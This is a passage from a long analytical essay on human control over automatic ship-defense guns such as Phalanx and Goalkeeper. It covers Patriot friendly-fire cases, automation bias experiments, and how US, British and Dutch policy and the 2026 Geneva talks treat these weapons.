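Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each engagement, and an automatic mode like the one on the ship guns. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system that defended against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told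 crews not to use it.

Attitudes changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts note that a congressional report later put the share at less than 9%. By then the Army trusted the system, and it went on to reduce Patriot crews' training and experience.

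In March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the friend-or-foe check. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. British investigators also criticized the classification rules, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

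Commanders then kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that someone could take a second look before the system could fire. About a week later, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. Hawley believes that the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile that was fired homed in on a US Navy F-18.

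Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 50%, but even 2% would be bad.

The general who asked for the investigation described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay fully alert through long periods when nothing unusual happens. Supervising a machine also gives operators less practice at doing the job themselves. When something goes wrong, they are slower to notice and take over, and they suddenly have too much to do.

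Longer training would help, but only if it included difficult cases. Before 2003, Patriot crews mostly learned drills by rote, which prepared them badly for unfamiliar situations. The Army later taught operators to check the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in subsequent tests when events departed from the script. He concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode. A rule requiring human control had made little difference, because people treated a "warm body" at the console as enough to satisfy it.

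This is an insider's account, not a controlled study, and it does not measure how quickly operators lost concentration or how often they stopped a mistaken engagement. Hawley also had a position to defend, because he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992. But that warning also makes his explanation more credible. One of the Army's own investigators told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

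### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Experiments can measure automation bias more precisely, though with less realistic tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each one was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

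Participants who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that they recognize its limits as they learn more.

Changing an answer after good advice is often sensible, so those percentages are not error rates. The participants also had reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 right in five practice rounds with two possible answers, barely better than guessing. Being good at the task seems to make people less dependent on the machine. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice only 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

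Soldiers may behave differently from the general public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report results for 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who took the same test in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

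The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate the risk when the machine is wrong. For wrong advice alone, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the source of the advice had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5% of the time) than when testing was still under way (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

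This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training reduces automation bias. The two groups took the test about three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets were also better at recognizing the aircraft, identifying 77% correctly in practice compared with 52% for the public. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but other differences between the groups could still explain it.

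Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. On a warship, the equivalent mistake would be to ignore a real missile. The figure probably exaggerates the problem, though. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it counts 516 of them, which seems too many. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of rounds, so there should be about 519 trials with advice, and the advice should contradict the cadet in only half of them. The 516 therefore seem to include trials in which cadets kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

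The paper uses the Vincennes as a real example of people rejecting correct machine output, on the grounds that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian. But according to Bode and Watts, the Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types. The crew certainly misread a correct height, but it is much less clear that they overruled a correct identification.

The experiments also differ from automatic mode because participants who did nothing kept their own answers, whereas an operator who does nothing lets the gun proceed. The cadets' reluctance to change their minds helped protect them from bad advice, but the same reluctance in an operator supervising a gun could allow a mistaken shot.

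The test is closer to manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to follow a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has not alerted them to a problem. These errors matter most in automatic mode.

Experienced crews might show less automation bias than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, and the studies that did find bias under such conditions found only weak signs of it. Many of the other studies recruited online workers who had no stake in the outcome and may not have tried very hard, whereas an operator whose ship is under threat has a strong reason to try.

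A reliable weapon may still encourage the bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a gun almost never picks the wrong target, its crew gets little practice in questioning its choice of targets.

### What carries over to Phalanx and Goalkeeper

None of these researchers tested a Phalanx or Goalkeeper crew. A direct test would put trained sailors at the console for a full watch with the gun in simulated automatic mode. At some point a friendly aircraft that matched the target profile would appear, and the researchers would record whether the crew stopped the gun before it fired. Navies may have run such tests in training without publishing the results.

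Until there is such a test, the evidence from other systems has to serve, and some of it applies better than the rest.

The guns are easier to understand than Patriot. Patriot sorts tracks into aircraft and several kinds of missile and runs on more than 3.5 million lines of code, whereas Phalanx applies a few simple tests of movement. A trained operator can learn those tests and their weaknesses, and so can meet Bode and Watts's condition of understanding the system. But an operator who knows that a friendly jet might pass the tests cannot identify the jet's track from that knowledge alone.

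Because the guns have a shorter range than Patriot, a captain has to keep friendly aircraft out of only a few square kilometres, which is much easier than keeping them out of a Patriot battery's airspace. Hawley objected to Patriot's automatic mode partly because its designers had borrowed it from Safeguard, a system with a much emptier sky. That objection has less force for a warship alone in mid-ocean, since its surroundings are something like Safeguard's, but a ship in a busy strait is in a position more like Patriot's.

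Short range also leaves less time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. Phalanx opens fire about 18 seconds after radar lock against a subsonic missile, and eight seconds after lock against one at Mach 2. Its crew cannot call back the rounds. If a well-trained Patriot crew would struggle to question its system in a minute, a gun crew is unlikely to do so reliably in eight seconds.

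The vigilance problem should be almost the same on ships, because it comes from long quiet watches, whatever the weapon. Operators could be unsure of the weapon's mode as easily on a ship as in a Patriot battery, as the conflicting accounts of Stark's gun suggest.

An operator's practical ability to stop the gun when it should not fire therefore depends largely on time. An operator watching a boat approach has minutes to look at it through a camera, ask the bridge about it and switch to manual mode. An operator who first notices a fast target when the gun locks on can still press a button to stop the gun, but has little chance of finding out whether there is a reason to do so.

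### Control exercised in advance

These findings matter less if control over the gun does not depend on the final seconds. On this view, the commander exercises control by setting the minimum speed, choosing the sector, checking the surroundings and enabling automatic mode. The commander has therefore decided what the gun may shoot before a missile appears. The operator's veto is an extra safeguard and need not be strong, just as we don't expect a sailor who has fired a shell to control it in flight.

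Hawley partly supports this argument despite his criticism of Patriot. He accepts that some attacks, such as many ballistic missiles arriving together, require a high level of automation. Operators who supervise too closely during such attacks, and give the system too little freedom to act, can be overwhelmed. A ship facing several fast missiles is in much the same position.

Bode and Watts reject the argument. They hold that the interaction between person and machine is decisive because it concerns the moment when the weapon is used, and that limits set beforehand can fail. Their cases support the second point, but they involve weapons that cover large areas of shared airspace, so they do not show that advance limits fail for a short-range gun in open water. The cases also do not show that a late human decision is safer than an early one, since the people who ordered the Vincennes to fire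 decided at the last moment.

The argument from advance control is convincing for a few minutes of automatic fire against an expected missile attack, because the commander's information is recent and little besides a missile is likely to match the target profile.

A commander's judgement that it is safe to enable automatic mode becomes less reliable the longer the mode stays on. Bode and Watts note in a footnote that the surroundings may change, and the system may engage several targets, before a person next intervenes. Suppose a commander finds no friendly aircraft within 100 nautical miles and enables automatic mode. A friendly jet flying at 550 knots from just outside that range could reach the ship in 11 minutes. To keep the original judgement valid through a six-hour watch, somebody would have to repeat the check more than 30 times. Merchant ships are less of a problem, because one moving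 at 15 knots would take nearly seven hours to cover the same distance.

One early decision can also cover several attacks. Goalkeeper carries enough ammunition for 17 seconds of fire, or five to eight bursts of two to three seconds. If the commander has chosen the wrong settings, the gun could repeat the mistake with each burst until somebody notices. A person who approves each shot can also be wrong every time, but has a chance to notice the mistake before each one.

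The Patriot cases show two more ways advance control can fail. The rules that misclassified the Tornado were already too broad before the battery detected it. The F-18 was lost despite an additional check that commanders had set up, because the officer in charge did not know what the launchers would do when they became ready. Rules set in advance protect people only if everyone who can change the weapon's state knows its current state.

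Controlling the gun in advance therefore still requires somebody to keep track of the traffic and change the mode when the original assumptions no longer hold. This supervision is more manageable because that person usually has minutes to act rather than seconds. The extra time doesn't guarantee that the crew will act, since Stark's crew had 11 minutes and never took their gun off stand-by.

A crew could reduce the risk by enabling automatic mode for short periods and reviewing the traffic before each renewal. It could also agree to switch to manual as soon as a friendly aircraft came within a set distance, such as 50 nautical miles. A jet at 550 knots would take about five and a half minutes to cover that distance, which is more than enough time to change the mode. The operator would watch for one defined event instead of judging each target as it arrived. After several quiet hours, though,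 the operator might need an alarm to notice even that event.

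## What governments and treaty negotiators have said

Navies had used Phalanx and Goalkeeper for about thirty years before governments began writing policies on autonomous weapons. Most official texts since then would still allow the guns. Some give reasons that can be checked, such as what the guns shoot at. Others define autonomous weapons in a way that excludes the guns, which settles their legal position without showing that people control them well enough.

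### The first policies and reports

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It classed Phalanx among "automatic weapons defense systems" and treated these as a step toward such weapons. Docherty, its main author, thought the systems seemed less dangerous to civilians because they destroy incoming munitions rather than seeking out people. But an operator has only moments to override the computer, and she cited doubts that many operators would. She concluded that the systems needed further study.

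That was more cautious than her 2020 paper for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which she counted the override in the guns' favor. She did not explain there why she no longer had her earlier doubt.

The US Department of Defense published its own policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in the same week as *Losing Humanity*. Better known as Directive 3000.09, it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself, without manual control or a person in the loop. A captain who checks the traffic and switches Phalanx to automatic could therefore meet the requirement without approving any individual shot.

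The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. It exempts supervised weapons used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed platforms and bases, as long as the weapons do not select humans as targets. (A saturation attack uses more missiles or aircraft than the defenders can deal with one by one.) These weapons need only go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process.

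Phalanx fits this description so closely that the drafters very probably had it and similar systems in mind. They did not explain the exemption, but its conditions suggest three reasons: the crew has too little time to approve each shot, there are people to protect, and nobody is the intended target. A critic can test these reasons. For instance, the case for the exemption is weaker if an attack leaves plenty of time.

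In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to suspend work on "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on rules. Defense Daily's *Navy's Phalanx Cited In U.N. Report Critical Of Autonomous Targeting* presented Phalanx as one of the weapons that Heyns said needed more scrutiny.

Heyns did not single out Phalanx for criticism, however. He listed it and its land-based version among existing systems with some degree of autonomy, and wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. Yet his definition of those robots was close to the usual definition of autonomous weapons, which Phalanx meets in automatic mode. Heyns did not explain why the gun fell short of his own definition, so his report is an early case of somebody accepting it, or at least passing over it, without giving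 a reason.

### British and Dutch positions

In 2014 the British government said that a human must authorize weapons release, even with Phalanx. This seems to conflict with the US Navy's training course, which describes a firing sequence that does not pause for an order in automatic mode.

"Authorize" probably referred to the decision to switch on automatic mode. The statement would then be accurate, but it would give most listeners the wrong idea, because one authorization could cover every target that appeared for hours afterwards. The Royal Navy may instead have used the gun only in manual mode, but this is less likely because it would have meant giving up automatic fire against the fastest missiles, which is the main reason to own a Phalanx.

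Britain also used an unusually narrow definition of an autonomous system. Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, quotes it in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his written evidence to a parliamentary committee. Under the definition, an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Phalanx cannot understand intent, so it falls well outside the definition. Enemark thought the definition would cover only some highly sophisticated future AI.

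The definition allowed the Ministry of Defence to say that it neither operated lethal autonomous weapons nor planned to develop any, while British warships carried Phalanx. Under the US definition, the claim that it operated none would be difficult to defend. Enemark urged the government to bring its definition closer to those of the US and the Red Cross. He complained that people often argued about the word "autonomy" instead of asking why a particular weapon should be allowed or forbidden.

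The Dutch government had a more direct interest in the answer because a Dutch company had built Goalkeeper and the Dutch navy relied on it. In 2015, a joint report by the government's advisory council on international affairs and its advisory committee on international law defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. The government adopted this definition in 2016 and took it to the talks in Geneva.

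Whether Goalkeeper meets the definition depends on what "stop" means. The console has a control that stops the gun, which would take Goalkeeper outside the definition, but the operator may have no time to use it against a fast missile detected late.

Besides defining the problem away, the Dutch advisers argued that people exercise control in a "wider loop", which includes planning, choosing a suitable weapon and deciding to deploy it, as well as the moment of firing. This is the argument from advance control, and it is a valid reason to accept Goalkeeper, provided the crew keeps its decision up to date.

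In 2021, a second joint report by the two bodies recommended banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones. The government broadly agreed in 2022. Goalkeeper fits best in the partially autonomous group, because a crew sets its limits and watches over it. The Dutch position had moved from a definition that could leave the gun out to one under which it would be legal but regulated.

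### American reasons and the 2023 revision

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, later gave the reasons that the directive had left unstated. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) writes that the US military has used supervised defensive systems since the 1980s, and that they have an automatic mode because a large raid would overwhelm human operators. He considers them acceptable because operators can override them and quickly return them to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

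Work's examples are Patriot and Aegis, not Phalanx, and they are awkward choices. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with those same controls available. He attributes the Aegis cruiser Vincennes's destruction of an airliner to overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. He may be right, but that supports helping operators understand what they see and does little to show that they can catch a machine's mistake.

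Work's history also shows that the Pentagon did not accept every autonomous weapon it could build. In the 1990s and 2000s it developed a small loitering weapon that would search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for missile launchers and attack any it recognized. The weapon passed its tests, but the department's leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong target, especially as the search grew longer or wider.

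Phalanx compares favorably with the loitering weapon overall, because the gun covers a far smaller area at any moment and waits for something to approach the ship. But the Pentagon's reasons for rejecting the loitering weapon also support limiting how long Phalanx stays activated.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the update and co-authored the automation bias experiments, called it "not a major policy change". The definition of an autonomous weapon stayed almost the same. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text dropped the word "human" before "operator".

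The exemption for defensive weapons changed more. The table compares its 2012 wording with the wording in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

| Condition | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | Anything except humans selected as targets | "Materiel targets" |
| Kind of attack | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same for bases and crewed craft, but not stated for uncrewed craft |
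| Bases | "Static defense of manned installations" | Installations with personnel, including defense by a weapon placed elsewhere |
| Ships and vehicles | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | Crewed platforms, with onboard or networked weapons, and uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations |

It is unclear how either version would apply to boats and helicopters. As with the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people "directly", someone could argue that the gun selects the craft, not the people inside.

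The condition about the kind of attack is more useful. Automatic fire at a single boat would probably fall outside the exemption, because an attack that leaves the crew minutes to decide is hardly time-critical and one boat cannot saturate the ship's defenses. Fire at a swarm of fast boats might qualify. The 2012 text also barred senior commanders from using weapons outside the exempted roles without specific approval, so the limit applied to how crews used a gun as well as to what engineers built.

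Part of the original case for automatic fire was that sailors on board may die if a gun waits too long. The new permission covers uncrewed craft, where the navy would lose the ship but no crew. That loss could still be serious, particularly if the vessel was protecting others, but it is harder to justify the same risk to a passing aircraft. The drafters also left out the requirement for a time-critical or saturation attack, so the weapon could fire automatically even when an operator had time to decide.

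Supervision is also likely to be weaker, because the operator would be on another ship or on shore and would depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam. The 2012 directive required that even semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not pick new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 exemption requires an operator to supervise the weapon but does not state what the weapon must do if the link fails.

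The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that these additions had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. A self-defense weapon on such a robot would not need senior review if an operator supervised it and it fired only at equipment. The exemption originally covered weapons much like Phalanx, a ship's last defense against missiles. It now also covers weapons that are supervised and fire at equipment, as Phalanx does, but lack the same urgent need to protect people. The directive gives no reason for the extension.

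An exempted weapon must still undergo realistic testing, and its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to turn functions on and off. Officials are also supposed to record why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent, but that would help outsiders only if the Pentagon also published the exemption records.

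The exemption is stricter than the rest of the directive in one respect, because a ship's gun avoids review by senior officials only if somebody supervises it. Work stresses that US policy does not require every autonomous weapon to have a person in or on the loop, since those officials can approve a weapon without one. The exemption does not specify how much time or information the supervisor must have.

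### Phalanx before a British committee

In 2023, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International gave evidence to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into AI in weapons. Amnesty wants a treaty that would require meaningful human control and ban weapons that target people. When members asked her about existing defensive systems such as the Royal Navy's Phalanx, she replied, "If it is targeting humans, yes," according to *Phalanx under fire* (Allison, 2023), an article first published by the UK Defence Journal.

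The headline suggested that campaigners wanted to ban the gun. Coyle's answer was conditional, and the condition excludes the gun's main job of destroying missiles. Defense Daily had drawn a similar conclusion from the Heyns report ten years earlier. In both cases, the defense press presented statements mostly about other weapons as an attack on Phalanx.

She accepted the gun on the grounds that its targets are not people, so her acceptance has a limit. She would presumably object if a crew used automatic mode against boats, although her short reply did not address craft with people aboard.

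Enemark raised a different problem with the same committee, arguing that human control is less meaningful if a person can give it away at the flick of a switch, because the design makes it easy to yield to temptation. He was writing about weapons in general, but the description fits Phalanx well, because a crew under pressure can switch in a moment from approving every shot to approving none.

Work treats nearly the same feature as a safeguard, because a crew can take back control just as quickly. Who is right depends on how crews use the switch. Stark's crew never took the gun off stand-by, which suggests that temptation isn't the only danger. In the accidents at practice targets, crews made the opposite mistake. Rules on who may change the mode and when could reduce both risks, but navies keep them secret.

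In its December 2023 report, the committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. Britain therefore no longer needs the old definition to keep Phalanx out of that category, but it has not said which category the gun belongs to.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. No revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the latest available.

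The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not mention the exemption for defensive weapons. Since earlier administrations of both parties kept or widened that exemption, a new version is unlikely to remove it. A further extension to targets or situations that look less like a missile attack seems more plausible.

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill would require autonomous systems to let operators supervise and stop them, include a fail-safe way to return to manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets.

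Phalanx already has a manual mode and an operator's panel, so it would meet much of this without changes. The proposed register of failures, unintended behavior and near misses would be more useful for judging the guns. If it covered weapons already in service, it could show how often operators had stopped a gun that was about to fire at the wrong target, which nobody outside the navies can now estimate. But the public might not see the register, and the bill's future was uncertain. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

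### Defining the guns in or out

The states meeting in Geneva have never agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon, but in 2019 they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. That principle does not restrict guns like Phalanx and Goalkeeper, since every navy can name the commander responsible for them.

The main approaches would treat a gun in automatic mode very differently.

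| Approach | Supporters | Effect on Phalanx and Goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | Britain in the past, China, Russia | The guns are outside the rules in every mode |
| Broad definition, with limits on use | ICRC, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the Netherlands since 2022 | The guns are covered but legal, with limits on targets, time and place |
| Broad definition, with an exemption from review | United States, in its own policy | The guns are covered but need no senior approval for supervised defense against materiel targets |
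| Voluntary norms | United States, in Geneva | The guns gain no new legal duties |

In 2018, China proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn and extend their own abilities. Phalanx meets neither condition because it has a stop control and follows fixed rules. Russia has argued that existing automated systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons.

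There are respectable reasons for a narrow definition. It directs attention to weapons that might cause new kinds of harm, and it reassures navies that a treaty will not disarm their ships. States that already own the guns are also more likely to join a treaty that excludes them. Although these are reasons to leave the guns out of negotiations, they are not evidence that a crew can recognize a friendly aircraft in time.

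A narrow definition would also leave later versions of the guns unregulated. Phalanx's newer targets and sensor links would not have made it autonomous under the old British definition, because none of them enabled the gun to understand its commander's intent.

Supporters of a broad definition want to define the weapons by what they do after activation. They can then allow the guns because of specific limits, as the Campaign and the ICRC do. A state that wanted to extend automatic fire to a new class of targets would have to show that the limits still held. However, navies would have to accept international rules on equipment they regard as proven, and under the ICRC's proposal they could lose automatic mode in busy straits.

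The draft text the Geneva expert group was discussing in 2025 was closer to the broad approach. It described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Automatic mode fits that description. One could argue that the guns aren't "lethal" because destroying a missile kills nobody, but that argument is weak for guns that can also fire at crewed aircraft.

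### The 2026 Review Conference

The expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, and states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. More than half of them wanted to begin treaty negotiations. The legal news service Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covers these weapons.

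The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the wording weakened over the last two days. He plainly favors a treaty, but his account of the successive drafts is detailed.

The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were in square brackets, which usually means that states have not agreed on them. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Another passage suggested that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

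On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the convention is already a framework with protocols attached. In later versions it became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

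States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft it and will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

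The most important loss for ship-defense guns was the word "restrictions". Hardly anyone in Geneva was asking for a prohibition that would cover Phalanx firing at missiles, and Stop Killer Robots complained mainly about the delay in banning autonomous weapons that target people. Restrictions were the part of a treaty most likely to affect the guns, because they could have limited how long and where crews use automatic mode and what the guns may fire at.

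States can still put such limits into the instrument, since the mandate does not forbid them. But any state that operates the guns can block wording it dislikes, and the United States has the most at sea. If the group only restates existing law, captains will have the same duties as today, including the duty to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. That duty already applies to the choice to use automatic mode near merchant ships and airliners. It does not specify a number of minutes, a distance or a list of targets, so each navy would keep setting those for itself.

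## Does the passing verdict rest on principle or on long acceptance?

Hardly anyone in Geneva wanted to stop the guns from firing at missiles. One explanation is that the guns have features that would justify accepting any weapon that had them. Another is that people had grown used to the guns long before anyone wrote a standard of human control. If the features matter, a new weapon with the same features should also pass, and the old guns should be judged less favorably when crews use them in ways that lack those features. If familiarity matters more, the guns should keep passing however crews use them.

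### The case for principle

There are good reasons to accept Phalanx that don't depend on how long it has been in use. It fires at missiles, usually where few civilians are at risk, and waits for an attack instead of searching for targets. People may also die if it doesn't fire.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) base their requirements for human control on the three familiar arguments against autonomous weapons, about lawful attacks, accountability and dignity, rather than on existing weapons. They treat control as meaningful if it answers those arguments. All three arguments are weak when a missile is approaching a ship in open water.

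Enemark reaches a similar result with a different argument. He argues that destroying an object is morally less serious than killing a person, and that a weapon is less likely to hit the wrong thing in a "low-clutter" setting, such as most sea and air environments. Lighter control can be enough under those conditions. He accepts supervised operation, which he calls a "red-light" arrangement, when having a long time to intervene matters less morally. His argument does not rely on Phalanx or any other existing gun.

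Some of the published criteria conflict with current or past military practice, which suggests they were not written only to approve what armed forces already do. Docherty cites the treaties against landmines, chemical weapons and biological weapons as earlier bans on weapons that people cannot control after laying or releasing them. Armies had used landmines for decades before most states banned the anti-personnel kind in 1997. The Red Cross's 2026 proposal would bar warships from using automatic mode in busy straits. Amoroso and Tamburrini's later model would bar its use against crewed aircraft, which the US Navy advertises.

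### The case for acceptance

Phalanx had been at sea for 33 years when Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". The people who then defined the phrase knew about the gun, and some wrote as if its acceptability were already settled.

The clearest evidence comes from Docherty's 2020 answers about the treaty proposed by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She explained that the treaty's broad scope was meant "not to restrict the use of existing systems" but to keep new technology from crossing a line. She added that assessing existing systems might help states decide what meaningful human control means. States could therefore judge the guns by a standard based partly on the guns themselves. However, Docherty was trying to reassure governments, and she left them to decide how existing weapons fit.

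The British government also named Phalanx as an exception before it had defined meaningful human control. In November 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told the House of Lords that Britain was still working with others to define the term. In the same answer, which Bode and Watts reproduce, he said that people acquire all targets except in a few defensive systems such as Phalanx. Three years later, the UN's disarmament research institute observed that the international discussion had not been about weapons of this kind, which had long been in service.

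All this suggests that the verdict on the guns was rarely in doubt, so their passing is weaker evidence than it would be if they could easily have failed. It doesn't prove that anyone wrote a criterion to fit the guns. Those who wrote the criteria may have looked at the guns early on and accepted them for good reasons.

### The argument from precedent

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Crootof (2015) used the guns' long service as evidence in a legal argument. Campaigners for a ban claimed that autonomous weapons could never comply with the laws of war, and both they and their opponents mostly assumed that no such weapons existed yet. Crootof classed every weapon capable of autonomous operation as an autonomous weapon, including Phalanx and Goalkeeper. She argued that states were already using such weapons lawfully and "with little critique", so autonomous weapons could not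 be unlawful as a class.

This argument refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, because one lawful example is enough. Crootof also gives a reason that doesn't depend on custom. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if nobody could ever use it to hit lawful targets alone. Close-in guns fire at missiles and incoming planes, and she thinks it fair to presume that fit combatants are flying those planes. The guns therefore don't need to recognize a wounded soldier, which would be very difficult for a machine. That presumption is reasonable for an enemy jet on an attack run, but it was wrong for the Learjet that Cheng Kung shot down.

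Crootof relies more heavily on custom when she answers the philosopher Peter Asaro, who had argued that the law forbids delegating the decision to kill to an automated process. She replies that no treaty contains such a rule. She argues that any relevant custom supports the opposite view, because armed forces use many automated weapons that would break the rule and critics rarely object on that ground.

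Reading silence as approval has two problems. By Crootof's own account, almost everyone believed that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and people who did not think of Phalanx as autonomous can hardly have been endorsing its autonomy. It is also unclear what they had accepted. In a footnote, Crootof describes the close-in gun as a weapon that crews operate only in semi-autonomous modes. If that were true, its long service would show that states accept a gun capable of firing by itself, not that they accept letting it do so. It was not true of USS Jarrett in 1991, but navies do not publish how often crews use each mode.

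Crootof argues that a commander can take responsibility for judging proportionality in advance if little time passes between activating the weapon and firing it. When she wrote, she thought no autonomous weapon could lawfully go on a long mission or into an unknown environment, and she called for new international rules. Her argument from precedent therefore supports a gun that a crew switches on briefly in a place they have checked, but gives much less support to one that they leave on for weeks.

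Campaigners for a ban had already objected that a few narrow cases of lawful use should not legitimize autonomous weapons in general. Crootof answered that these cases were not hypothetical, and that the objection was about policy rather than law. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, have since made a moral case against autonomous weapons that is meant to hold even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. If they are right, people might have reason not to use even a lawful weapon.

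### Practice as an unspoken norm

Bode and Watts draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. They use "norm" to mean a shared understanding of what behavior is appropriate. A group can have a norm without ever writing it down or debating it.

In Bode and Watts's account, the norm for air defense developed gradually. Each time engineers automated another task to deal with faster missiles, the operator's role shrank, and the next upgrade started from that smaller role. After several decades, militaries treated supervising a machine as a normal amount of human control. When diplomats began discussing what "meaningful" human control should require, they could already find an undemanding answer in existing practice. Many navies share that practice, since Bode and Watts cite an estimate that more than 45 states operate about 2,000 close-in weapons of all kinds.

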